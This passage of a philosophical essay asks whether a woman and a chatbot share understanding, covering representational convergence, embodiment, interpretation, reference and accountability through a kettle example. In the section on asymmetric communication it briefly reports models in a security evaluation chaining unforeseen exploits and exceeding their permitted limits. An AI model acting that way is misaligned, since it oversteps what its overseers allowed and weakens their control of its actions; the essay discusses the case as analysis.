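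Defenders of convergence can reply that the human origin of the data is irrelevant. People write that steel stays hot because it does, so a brain and a network that both predict well must both have captured that fact. This reply assumes that text preserves enough of the world's structure for a reader to recover it, that brains and networks share enough tasks to need the same parts of that structure, and that both favour similar solutions. The first assumption is fairly safe for the order of the colours but much less safe for how a burn feels.

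Ramidi and Scharp accept that a shared geometry exists but doubt that it belongs to reality at its most fundamental level. It might come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from the particular environments people live in on Earth. To separate these explanations from the Platonic one, researchers would need evidence from learners whose data people had neither described nor selected, which they do not have so far.

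This dispute matters less for the woman and the chatbot, though, because they share the overlap under either explanation. Either both have modelled the world, or the chatbot has learnt human ways of describing it from people like her. The explanations have different consequences when people are wrong or have written little. A chatbot that had captured how kettles cool might correct a common mistake about them, while one that had only captured how people talk about kettles would repeat it.

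### What a matching structure represents

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that the evidence for convergence does not show what networks represent. In machine learning, a "representation" is any internal encoding that a network can use, whether or not it has content in the philosophers' sense. Landau and Keren argue that Huh and colleagues measure representation in the engineering sense, then draw a conclusion that requires the philosophical sense.

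Their main argument uses the problem of how a state can be wrong, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories of content. A state that responds to both hot kettles and photographs of steaming ones might be about heat alone, or about heat and pictures of it. If a second network has a state that responds to the same things, the two are perfectly aligned, but that doesn't settle what either state is about. Comparing more networks won't help, since they could all have the same ambiguity.

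Alignment also does not show that a single reality lies behind it. Landau and Keren note that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get closer to the truth over time. But networks trained on large datasets might develop similar structures just because those structures are useful, and the measurements would look the same.

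This objection doesn't show that networks lack content. Landau and Keren discuss Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a living person, assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. If content depends on a history of evolution or learning, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this, but argues that Swampman's states could acquire content as he acts, gets feedback and comes to repeat what works. Learning and design could similarly give a network's states functions, even though the network never evolved. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what particular activations do when a network performs a task, and which other parts of the network use them.

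They also identify a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge towards a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. The evidence partly supports this. Capable networks often represent the same things as similar, and text models' representations are alike enough to be translated into one another without examples. People probably share some of that structure, whether it comes from the world itself or from how people describe it. It is therefore reasonable to expect "hot", "steel" and "steam" to be related in similar ways for the woman and the chatbot. But a network of relations could match hers throughout without its "hot" being about heat. She learnt what "hot" is about partly by touching things.

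## The view that a living body anchors meaning

On the embodied view, the woman's word "hot" is about heat because heat can damage her body and she has learnt to act accordingly. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in terms of generative models. An organism's model has to control the interactions that keep it alive. To do this, it must predict what the organism will sense when it acts, and acting constantly tests those predictions. A generative AI system learns passively from data that people chose, so the paper argues that it misses something essential to genuine understanding.

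### Latent variables for acting

In *Neural representation in active inference*, Pezzulo and colleagues show how little an organism's latent variables need to resemble the world. Their example is a rodent that judges the distance to an object with its whiskers. The rodent could infer the distance as a latent variable, but a simulated rodent manages with only a variable for how widely its whiskers swing. Its model predicts that each forward sweep will end in a touch. If no touch comes, the animal swings its whiskers wider next time, and if they hit something unexpectedly, it swings them less. After a few sweeps, they just reach the object. A researcher could then work out the distance from the animal's internal state, but the animal uses that state only to set the size of its next sweep.

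Pezzulo and colleagues call this an action-oriented model, and they expect animals to have such models alongside others with explicit variables for places and objects. The woman's idea of a hot kettle plausibly mixes the two, since it covers both how hot the steel is and whether she can hold it. Psychologists call possibilities for action "affordances". *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that affordances depend on the body as well as the object, so she can safely lift a kettle that a toddler can't.

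The argument that text is no substitute for a body contains three claims: a learner has to act to discover what causes what, it has to act to find out whether its model is right, and something has to be at stake for it. A learner can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A laboratory robot can run experiments with nothing to lose, while a patient who can't move can test very little despite having a great deal at stake.

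### Learning what causes what

Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, illustrates the claim about causes with his cat. He usually sees the cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other to appear. Treading on the cat's tail does cause wailing and sometimes a scratch. A creature that has to choose its actions needs to distinguish causes from things that only occur together.

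The invented numbers for the kettle show why watching may not reveal it. Suppose a learner knows only whether there was steam and whether touching the metal hurt. Touching hurt about 90% of the time when there was steam and 8% of the time when there was none. Perhaps heat causes both the steam and the pain, or perhaps steam somehow makes metal painful to touch. The two accounts fit the data equally well, but they disagree about what would happen if someone stopped the steam from appearing. Write do(no steam) for that intervention, to distinguish it from merely seeing no steam:

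If heat causes both: p(pain | do(no steam)) = 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29

If steam causes pain: p(pain | do(no steam)) = p(pain | no steam) ≈ 0.08

More watching would not settle the matter, but a cloth over the spout and a few brave volunteers would.

In the kitchen, however, it was the chatbot that warned the woman not to rely on the steam. It could do so because text records what people did and what happened next, as well as which things go together. Some people, for example, have written about letting the steam out and burning their fingers anyway. Clark concedes this, although he co-wrote *Generating meaning*. He says words already record patterns among looks, tastes and sounds, and give AI systems "a real window onto our world". But he thinks these systems get only "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of the effects of action.

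Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a system can learn how to experiment by studying records of another program's experiments. They built artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. They trained a network only to imitate records of the expert's actions. D never affected E in those records, even indirectly.

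Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in worlds where D strongly affected E. It ran the experiments, found the unfamiliar connection and exploited it almost as well as possible. Its choices matched the ideal strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlations. But at this stage it needed to intervene rather than only watch.

Someone has to act for anyone to learn causes, but a learner can inherit both results and methods from others. Someone still has to act to discover causes that nobody has written about. If limescale makes a particular kettle click off too early, no text will mention it, and someone will have to fiddle with the kettle to find out.

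Choosing what to manipulate does seem to help people learn. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) examined rules under which an effect needs more than one cause at once. Adults had done badly on these rules in earlier studies, where they only watched. They did well, with fairly few tests, when they could test any combination of objects and decide when to stop.

### Putting a model to the test

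Action can reveal mistakes as well as causes. Clark compares a language model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but can't conduct any. He thinks that poking and prodding things anchors a model to the world it describes, because the results can show that the model is wrong. The chatbot predicted that the steel might still burn, but it couldn't check. It suggested that the woman check with her hand, and it will learn the result only if she reports it.

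*Generating meaning* first appeared online in 2023. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov replied the same year in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models already fit active inference, except that they mostly lack a way to perceive the effects of their actions. They count a model's outputs as actions because these change what people do and write. If the woman uses the handle, the chatbot has affected the world through her. An animal senses at once what its movement did, but developers at the time trained a new language model only about once a year, and the consequences of the old model's outputs mostly didn't feed into the new one.

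Kulveit and colleagues expected this loop to tighten in three ways. Developers could train the next model on web pages containing the last one's output, fine-tune it on conversations with users, or update it continuously as users respond. Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter loop would make models more inclined to change the world to fit their predictions, as organisms do according to active inference. Their argument depends on active inference being right about where agency comes from.

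They also aptly compare learning without such a loop to being someone whose only sensation is other people's conversation, which jumps every few minutes to a different year and different speakers. If he hears that a woman drew her sword and denounced some heretics, he can't tell whether this is history, a fantasy story or a video game. Likewise, a language model learns from descriptions of kettles in manuals, novels and insurance claims, without being able to look at any of the kettles.

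This reply shows that language models aren't wholly passive, but acting on the world isn't the same as testing a model of it. Someone who posts advice and never reads the answers is acting without testing. In the kettle conversation, the chatbot does test its model if the woman writes back that her palm feels barely any warmth, because its predictions will then change. But it will usually give the next person with that kettle the same warning as before.

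A tester must also separate the effects of its own actions from other changes in the world. *Grounded world models* describes how animals do this. When the brain commands a movement, it sends a copy of the command to the sensory systems, which discount the expected effects, so whatever remains probably comes from outside. Kulveit and colleagues note that a language model's output becomes part of its input. Once the chatbot has written that the kettle is hot, that sentence influences its next prediction alongside anything the woman reports.

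### Having something at stake

A system could discover causes and test its predictions without any result being good or bad for it. According to Pezzulo and colleagues in *Grounded world models*, organisms are different because they model the inside of their bodies as well as the outside world. The brain infers hunger, thirst, cold and pain as hidden states that explain signals from inside the body, and tries to prevent shortages. An organism therefore has needs and goals from the start, whereas developers usually give an AI system its goals later.

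Active inference combines curiosity and need in one quantity, expected free energy. An organism prefers the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, G(π), where

−G(π) = expected information gain about z + expected value of log p\*(x)

As before, z is the hidden state and x is the observations the plan would bring about. The distribution p\* gives high probability to the observations the organism prefers, such as a body temperature of 37°C or an unburnt palm.

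Suppose the woman has seen steam and wants to know whether the metal is hot, and that touching it and holding her palm close to it would be equally reliable tests. On the earlier numbers, the expected information gain is about 0.14 either way. If p\* gives a burn a probability of one in a thousand, touching the metal carries a penalty of about 6.2 on the same scale, and holding her palm close carries almost none. Her stake in not getting burnt is therefore the only reason that holding her palm close is the better plan.

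The chatbot also recommended the better plan, but it did so because people have written about burns and because its developers trained it to give answers that people prefer. If the woman burns herself, nothing happens to the chatbot. *The Problem of Meaning* argues more generally that the information a computer processes means something only to its users. It suggests that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own if it had to minimise expected free energy. One objection is that such a program might only be a model of an autonomous agent, and that a real one might need a material body. A programmer can easily write "avoid burns" into p\*, but it is much harder to say when that preference would belong to the program rather than the programmer.

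Stakes might matter to content because they supply a standard of error. If the woman classes the kettle as safe to hold and it burns her, she was wrong, whatever anyone thinks about it. This would help explain how a state can misrepresent something. However, survival may not be the only source of such standards, because learning or design might also give a state a function, as Shea suggests for Swampman and as Landau and Keren allow for networks.

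The claim is most plausible for words such as "hurt", "careful" and "fragile", which concern what is bad for someone or something. It is less plausible for "steel" or "80 degrees". An engineer can understand the melting point of tungsten even if it makes no difference to her well-being. A defender of the embodied view would answer that her abstract thinking still grew out of a life spent moving around and needing things. As evidence for this, *Grounded world models* cites an experiment in which rats held down a lever while a sound changed in pitch, then released the lever at a target pitch. Some of the brain cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place also fired at particular pitches. If people similarly reuse navigation circuits to think about abstract things, that explains how human thought came about, but it doesn't show that a system with a different history couldn't think about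 the same things.

Having something at stake isn't enough for sharing an understanding of kettles either. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held a worm still and recorded from 109 of its neurons, they found activity that corresponded to moving forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues regard this as a minimal grounded model, mainly of the worm's own movements. The worm has a body to keep alive, as the woman does, but it doesn't share her understanding of kettles.

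### Agents with tools and robots

Language-model agents can now choose an intervention, carry it out through software and read the result, whereas Clark wrote in early 2024 that AI systems had no practical ability to intervene in the world. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents randomly generated systems of causes and effects to investigate, so that they couldn't rely on anything they had read. The agents recovered the hidden structure more accurately when they combined observation with intervention. Even strong agents had trouble when they could only intervene, and many stopped too early. Making them check their conclusions for consistency helped.

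In a smaller experiment, *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) had a language model find which factor caused a given result. The model needed about three queries on average when it could suggest switching factors on and off, compared with about five when it could only watch them change at random. This small task illustrates what tools add. A chatbot connected to the woman's kettle and a thermometer could heat the water, predict how fast the steel would cool and compare its prediction with the reading. This would let it learn about that kettle and test its model of it without having anything we would normally call a body. It would remember what it learned only if it kept notes or someone trained it further.

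Robots can give a model signals from touch, movement and temperature. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, accept that a model trained on such signals might have a more grounded understanding of "force" or "temperature" than one trained on language alone. But *Grounded world models* objects that developers still train robots' models mostly on data that people have selected, and leave acting to a shorter, later stage. Many of these models start from a language model and add the other senses afterwards, whereas children sense and act before they learn language. A child who hears "be careful with that cup, it's fragile" has usually handled cups already, and perhaps broken one.

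It isn't clear that the order matters. *Shared worlds, shared minds* allows that with enough varied data, agency might be unnecessary, though a system that learns only from people may be unable to go beyond what people know. *Grounded world models* adds that active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some things, such as space, and that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential. This is more cautious than *Generating meaning*, which called the testing of models through action essential to genuine understanding. (The later papers are partly asking a different question, about what it takes to build capable machines.)

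Given agents and robots, the claims about causes and testing now mark only a difference of degree between organisms and machines, in how much a system acts and how well it learns from the results. The claim about stakes still stands, because neither a thermometer nor a gripper gives a system anything of its own to lose. *Grounded world models* describes present systems as largely lacking goals and autonomy.

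Even a robot with something to lose wouldn't necessarily share the woman's understanding. Suppose its rubber grip softens at 120°C and it has learnt, through accidents that damaged it, to avoid anything hotter. Its category of "too hot to hold" would be anchored in its own body, and it would hand her a kettle at 90°C. *Shared worlds, shared minds* warns more generally that a system which learnt by itself through interaction might understand the world in ways that people couldn't follow.

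Pezzulo, Parr and Friston therefore suggest that AI systems learn alongside people, as a footballer learns to pass by playing with others who are ready to receive the ball. A robot that helped in the woman's kitchen could see her snatch her hand away from the steel and learn to use her limit when passing things to her. They hypothesise that systems trained this way would form representations that match people's from the outset, but they describe the approach as largely unexplored. The robot would also learn reliably what is too hot for her, though it could never feel a burn. The chatbot already gets roughly the same knowledge from text, but the robot could check it by watching her hand.

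## The view that understanding lies in interpretation and public practice

Suppose the robot in the woman's kitchen becomes very good at its job. It hands her only what she can hold, warns her in time and gives sensible answers when she asks why. On the interpretive view, whether the two understand each other depends on how they respond to each other's words and actions, which anyone else in the kitchen could observe. Someone who holds one of the other three views would still want to know whether the robot's model matches hers, or whether anything is at stake for the robot, but on the interpretive view neither question decides the matter.

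Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a well-known argument for looking outwards like this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a group of people who each have a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and they all say they know what a beetle is from looking in their own. The boxes might contain different things, things that keep changing, or nothing at all. If the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, it can't be to name what is in the box, because the contents make no difference to how they use the word. Wittgenstein accepted that people feel pain, but he rejected the idea that a word like "pain" gets its meaning from a private object that each speaker inspects.

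The woman and her grandmother may likewise feel different things when they touch hot steel and still understand each other's warnings. The chatbot differs from a speaker with an empty box because it takes part only in the talk. People who learn the word "burn" also learn to snatch a hand away, run the cold tap and feel sorry for whoever got hurt. The beetle story can be used to answer the complaint that a machine has no inner feeling for its words to name, but not the complaint that it is absent from most of what people do with those words.

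### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asks how anyone could work out what a speaker means without already knowing the speaker's language or beliefs. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. But what the speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If the speaker looks at a steaming kettle and assents to "gorp", he might mean that it is hot and be right, or mean that it is frozen and be badly mistaken.

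Davidson's solution is to work out meanings and beliefs together, on the assumption that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of him. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. It leaves room for mistakes: once "gorp" has fitted a dozen hot kettles, the interpreter can conclude that he is wrong about the thirteenth, which is cold. But if her interpretation makes him wrong about nearly everything, she has probably misread him. (More than one interpretation may fit all the evidence, as W. V. Quine had argued about translation.)

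In later work Davidson argued that what a person's words are about depends partly on interaction with a second person, which he called triangulation. When a child says "hot" near a kettle, the cause could be the kettle, the light that reaches her eyes or the activity in her nerves. If her father also reacts to the kettle, and each of them reacts to the other's reaction, then the kettle is their common cause, and her word is about the kettle. Davidson thought that without such an exchange there would be no fact about what she was thinking of, and no difference between being right and merely seeming right to herself. The kitchen robot could form such a triangle with the woman and the kettle, but the text-only chatbot can react to the kettle only through what the woman types.

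Daniel Dennett sets a less demanding condition for having beliefs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or by working out what it would be rational for it to do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Someone playing against a chess program seldom knows its physics or its code, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict richly and reliably in this way really does have beliefs. On his view, these beliefs are patterns in its behaviour and needn't correspond to separate items inside it. The degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's answers looks like such a pattern.

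On the convergence view, a sensible conversation is evidence that two sets of latent variables match, but the match is separate from the conversation, so the evidence can mislead. Davidson and Dennett treat joint behaviour as more like part of understanding itself, in the way that moving in time together is part of dancing together. Someone who had watched a couple waltz all evening would need no further evidence that they were dancing.

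This doesn't make one smooth exchange enough. The pattern includes what the parties would do if the questions changed, so the woman learns more about whether the chatbot understands her by objecting that the steam has stopped than by thanking it. (The pattern would also seem to include a machine that looked up stored replies, which many people find hard to accept.)

### Sharing content through a word's history

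Davidson didn't think present behaviour was enough to give words meaning, either. He imagined Swampman, a physical duplicate of himself created by chance, and held that its first words would mean nothing, however well they suited the occasion, because it had no history with the things they seemed to be about. This makes him an externalist, someone who believes that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as what caused people to use the word and how the rest of the community uses it. If externalists are right, two speakers can share content even when their internal models differ a great deal.

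Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. One of their examples is Twin Earth, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined as a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth can have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the first refers to H₂O and the second to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities have been talking about. Speakers with very different beliefs can also refer to the same thing. A botanist and someone who can't tell an elm from a beech both refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because the second speaker defers to experts like the first.

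They also describe Luke, a logic student who has read exactly one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. The name refers to Peano when Luke uses it because it reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone.

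Suppose a language model trains on Luke's sentence and then repeats it. Sceptics usually argue that a model has access only to the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form isn't enough, but point out that the words in the training text also have histories, which can determine their reference even if the model knows nothing about those histories. On this account, the chatbot's lack of experience with kettles is no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's ignorance of Peano.

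Reference depends instead on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is an open question, though they are unconvinced by the obvious reasons for saying no. Members may need to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but learning connections between words is what language models do best. Members may also need to intend their words to mean what they mean in the community. That intention can't involve much reflection, or small children would fail to refer to anything. It is harder to say whether a model can have even this slight sort of intention.

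Their final example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with anyone is through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano. Most people would say that he had joined the conversation. This is a good argument against the view that words can refer only with the help of the senses. But Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out, so a sceptic can accept that his words refer and still doubt that a chatbot's do.

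Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. He challenges the argument from Twin Earth by drawing on work about contrastive explanation, which concerns why one thing is the case rather than another. History may well explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but something else, perhaps in the speaker, could explain why it refers to anything at all. If so, a chatbot's words could have the right history and still lack whatever makes a word refer.

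Saul Kripke, who helped develop the idea that names refer through chains of use, required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Millière and Buckner describe two arguments that machines could use names to refer without this intention. One philosopher argues that a language model's design serves the same purpose, because the model works by continuing the patterns in its training text. Another rejects the requirement, since people sometimes pass on a name without intending anything by it.

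Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a machine can produce meaningful text without having a mind, as long as the text depends on its sources in the right way. A program that picks each word by matching the previous thousand words against its source texts copies whole passages, and the copies mean what the originals meant. A program that draws single words at random from those texts also copies each word, but any sentence it produces is an accident, like a sentence shaped in sand by the wind.

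This account has trouble with new names. If the chatbot draws a kettle out of keyboard characters and calls the spout Gerald, no chain of earlier uses connects the name with that spout. Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald respond by appealing to interpretation. On this view, the chatbot intends to name the spout if the best workable explanation of its behaviour includes that intention. Their externalism therefore relies on something close to Dennett's view.

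### Reference inside the model

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what could connect a model's internal states, as well as its words, with the world. They start from cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's puzzle about someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. That person can keep looking up strings of characters without learning what any of them stands for. A language model computes with vectors rather than characters, but its vectors also seem to connect only with each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding", including the sensorimotor kind, and argue that this puzzle is about referential grounding.

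Their solution relies on the model's history and on the functions of its internal states. Text carries information about kettles because people wrote it after dealing with kettles. But training a model to predict the next word seems to give its states only the function of helping to predict text. Millière and Buckner explain how later training could add another function. When people rank a model's answers and prefer accurate ones, training favours states that help the model get facts right, and those states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts. If this is correct, a text-only model can achieve referential grounding, and having a camera or a body does not guarantee it.

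The answers that raters reward strongly affect what a model's internal states track. If most raters wrongly believed that a kettle is safe once it stops steaming, training would favour a state that matched their belief over one that matched the temperature of the steel. Even when the raters are right, it is hard to say whether a state's function is to track heat or to track what people will accept about heat.

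Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any language model understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what purpose referential grounding serves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it gives the two parties a common subject, which they need before they can agree or disagree. But a common subject isn't enough for them to understand each other. A carpenter who asks an apprentice for beech may get elm, even though "beech" refers to the same tree for both of them. And Luke would learn little from a lecture on Peano's work if he kept waiting for Gödel's incompleteness proof.

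### When a machine's content differs from ours

All this assumes that if a machine means anything by its words, it means what a person would mean by them. The theorist M. Beatrice Fazi suggests instead that a language model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson uses another of Davidson's essays to object. Davidson doubted that we could make sense of a language wholly untranslatable into ours, because we recognise something as a language only by starting to interpret it, and that requires a background of shared beliefs. Denson argues that if a model's words mean anything, they are plausibly about the same world as everyone else's.

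A machine could share our world, though, and still sort it into different categories. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a town where people have started to die younger. A program searches hospital records, weather data and much else, and identifies the crucial factor. The examples it gives are some patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be real and important, yet correspond to no word or phrase in any human language. Even a program that writes fluent English could print "Lucie is high risk" and be using our words for a category of its own.

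Cappelen and Dever give two reasons Davidson's method might fail here. An interpreter could recognise that the program was sorting things intelligently but have no category that matched. It might also be impossible to apply the method at all, because it relies on identifying beliefs, desires and rational action, and the program might have none of these.

They suggest several ways people and such a program could still communicate. The two contents may be similar enough for the purpose, or one may contain part of the other, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Suppose the chatbot's "hot" groups scalding kettles with wobbly ladders and angry geese, because people warn each other about them all in a certain tone. In the kitchen, its category and the woman's would cover nearly the same things, so they could use the overlap to make tea. They might not discover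 that its category includes geese until she asked it about a farm.

Where there is no similar or overlapping content, people could look for content that plays a comparable role. "Ouch" expresses a pain without describing anything, but a listener who treats it as "I am in pain" will mostly respond well. People could also adopt the machine's category, for instance by calling the crucial factor "gloobish". They can easily stipulate that "gloobish" means whatever the program has found, but this doesn't teach anyone what that is. For the word to express the category itself, people would have to defer to the program as they defer to botanists about beeches. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer this way to something that may not know anything.

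Partial overlap helps only if the machine's states have content. If someone claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because some of its quartz crystals are on the upper left, we have no reason to think there is anything to translate. Cappelen and Dever propose to look at what content does for people, such as explaining their actions and letting them pass on information, and then ask whether a machine's states do something similar. The answer will depend partly on how alike human and machine ways of life are. Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever are more hopeful about lions, because lions resemble people in many of the relevant ways. AI systems plausibly lack a lion's appetites and fears, but people have built them to classify things that matter to people and not to lions, such as tumours and road signs.

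### Answering for what one says

Robert Brandom adds the requirement that to understand what someone says, we must keep track of what it commits them to and whether they are entitled to it. He calls this scorekeeping, and neither predictable behaviour nor overlapping content is enough for it. He describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot could learn to say "that's hot" whenever it sees steam, and be right as often as the woman is. But when she says it, she commits herself to other claims, for instance that a toddler shouldn't touch the kettle, and other people can ask how she knows. She is entitled to her claim if she saw steam, but if she was guessing, they can tell her so and trust her a little less next time.

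A chatbot is much better than a parrot at saying what follows from what, but it is less clear that a chatbot can commit itself to anything. Schlangen's distinction between symptoms and signals of understanding raised the same doubt. Fenoglio (2026) bases a general account on this doubt in *Asymmetric Communication*. He takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that communication is complete when the receiver interprets an utterance, whatever the sender had in mind. On this account, the woman and the chatbot do communicate, but she does all the scorekeeping.

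He defines the asymmetry by three conditions. First, only the receiver enforces correctness, so the woman judges whether the advice about the handle is accurate and relevant. Second, only people bear commitments and accountability, so if the handle burns her, the people who provided the chatbot or acted on its advice bear the consequences. Third, an output has practical standing only through what people do with it, so a reply that nobody reads has none, and one that she reads and rejects counts only as a rejected move.

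According to Fenoglio, a more capable system would meet the same three conditions and merely make them easier to forget. He relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and producing results that fit it. A machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct you and you can justify yourself. No feature of the machine alone could therefore make it a rule-follower.

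Fenoglio applies this even to systems that act well beyond what anyone intended. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security evaluation had chained together exploits that nobody foresaw and exceeded their permitted limits. Fenoglio describes this as a failure of containment rather than a case of autonomy, because people had set the objective and the limits and were accountable for the breach. He also thinks that messages between machines do not count as communication if no person ever reads or acts on them.

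It follows that no behavioural evidence could show that a machine has the standing of a participant. Some experiments suggest that language models can report on their own internal states, though unreliably. Fenoglio accepts these results but argues that a causal link between a state and a report doesn't make the report a commitment. Commitment depends on the speaker's position among others, who must be able to challenge what the speaker says and impose sanctions. The speaker must also bear the consequences when others withdraw the entitlement to say it.

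### Why interpretation and accountability give different verdicts

Interpretationists can be much more generous to machines. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that we should apply the same ordinary practice of recognising answers to language models as to people. On this view, a chatbot that answers questions must have the beliefs and intentions that answering requires. In their paper on alien content, by contrast, Cappelen and Dever found it plausible that AI systems had no beliefs or desires. One difficulty with ascribing beliefs to a model is that its answers can change with the wording of the question, so an interpreter may find no stable belief. But that is a matter of degree, and Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models were the most consistent.

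Fenoglio thinks this confuses a useful way of talking with a claim about what the system is. He cites Dennett to explain why people attribute mental properties to complicated machines, but Dennett wouldn't accept that distinction. For Dennett, if attributing beliefs to a system lets us predict much of its behavior reliably, then it has beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it does.

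The disagreement is about the role of norms. For Davidson and Dennett, the interpreter needs norms of rationality to find a pattern in what a speaker does. The speaker has to fit the pattern well enough, but nobody has to hold him to it. For Brandom and Fenoglio, a commitment is a status within a community, and a perfectly predictable system could have no commitments. For example, the woman may correctly predict that a vending machine will keep her coin, but she can't sensibly accuse it of theft.

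The kettle conversation raises some doubt about Fenoglio's first condition. When the woman wrote that the steam had stopped, the chatbot told her that this didn't make the kettle safe, so it seems to have been assessing her reasons. Fenoglio would answer that the correction counts only if she accepts it, but the same is true of a correction from a neighbour. The neighbour differs from the chatbot in that he can be embarrassed if he is wrong, and can remind her next week of what she said. So the second condition, about who is accountable, seems to distinguish the two more than the first does.

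Understanding may not require accountability, however. A three-year-old can understand "don't touch, it's hot" well before anyone holds her accountable for what she says about what is hot. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly warn against setting a higher standard for reference in language models than in children. A follower of Brandom could reply that adults treat the child from the start as someone who is learning to answer for herself. This is true, but that treatment depends on the adults as much as on the child, and they could in principle choose to treat a machine the same way.

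A more direct objection is that Fenoglio has made his view impossible to test, since he says in advance that nothing a machine does could count against it. He replies that this is deliberate, because his criterion concerns a position rather than a capability. The reply has some merit. We find out whether a woman is a judge by checking whether anyone has appointed her, since she could know the law very well without being a judge. Similarly, we could test whether a machine has the standing to make commitments by examining our institutions instead of the machine.

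Fenoglio says that the asymmetry isn't a temporary limitation of the technology. He rules out only that a machine could acquire a normative position by itself, through better performance, and leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. Suppose a court could fine an AI agent for dangerous advice about kettles and take the fine from money the agent had earned. The agent might then be answering for its words, or the arrangement might just be a new kind of insurance for its owner. It is hard to tell which without knowing whether losing the money could matter to the agent.

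## Whether making the same predictions guarantees matching concepts

Suppose the woman and the chatbot came to agree about everything that both of them could check. On the interpretive view, that would mostly settle whether they understood each other. The shared-model and convergence views also need to assume that two parties who make the same predictions explain what they observe with the same latent variables. The best-known reasons for doubting this assumption come from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

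### Theories that agree on every observation

Quine pointed out that two scientific theories could agree about every possible observation and still posit different things. In a trivial case, someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one, because the old claims about molecules are now claims about electrons. But if both words name things that nobody observes directly, the two books make the same predictions. Quine thought most people would call this one theory in two vocabularies, since swapping the words back translates one book into the other.

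An example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré suggests that two theories can make the same predictions with different concepts. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere, and everything, including rulers, shrinks as it moves away from the centre. No measurement could tell the two apart. But the second theory uses the concept of a centre of space, and nothing in the first corresponds to it, so swapping words won't turn one theory into the other.

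In 1975 Quine asked whether every theory has a rival that makes the same predictions, contradicts it and isn't just the same theory reworded. He left the question open. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proves that a very large class of theories do have such rivals, namely all consistent theories that posit infinitely many unobservable things and whose axioms a computer program could list. The result concerns theories written in formal logic, and a rival can exist that nobody would be tempted to believe. Even so, making the same predictions can't by itself guarantee that two parties have the same concepts.

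In a separate argument about translation, Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She can safely translate the whole utterance as "Look, a rabbit", but it is less clear what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, or to rabbit parts still attached to a rabbit, since neither ever appears without the other. She could make either translation work by adjusting how she translates words such as "same" and "one". Quine also made the stronger claim that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still disagree about whole sentences. He thought no further fact would make one manual right.

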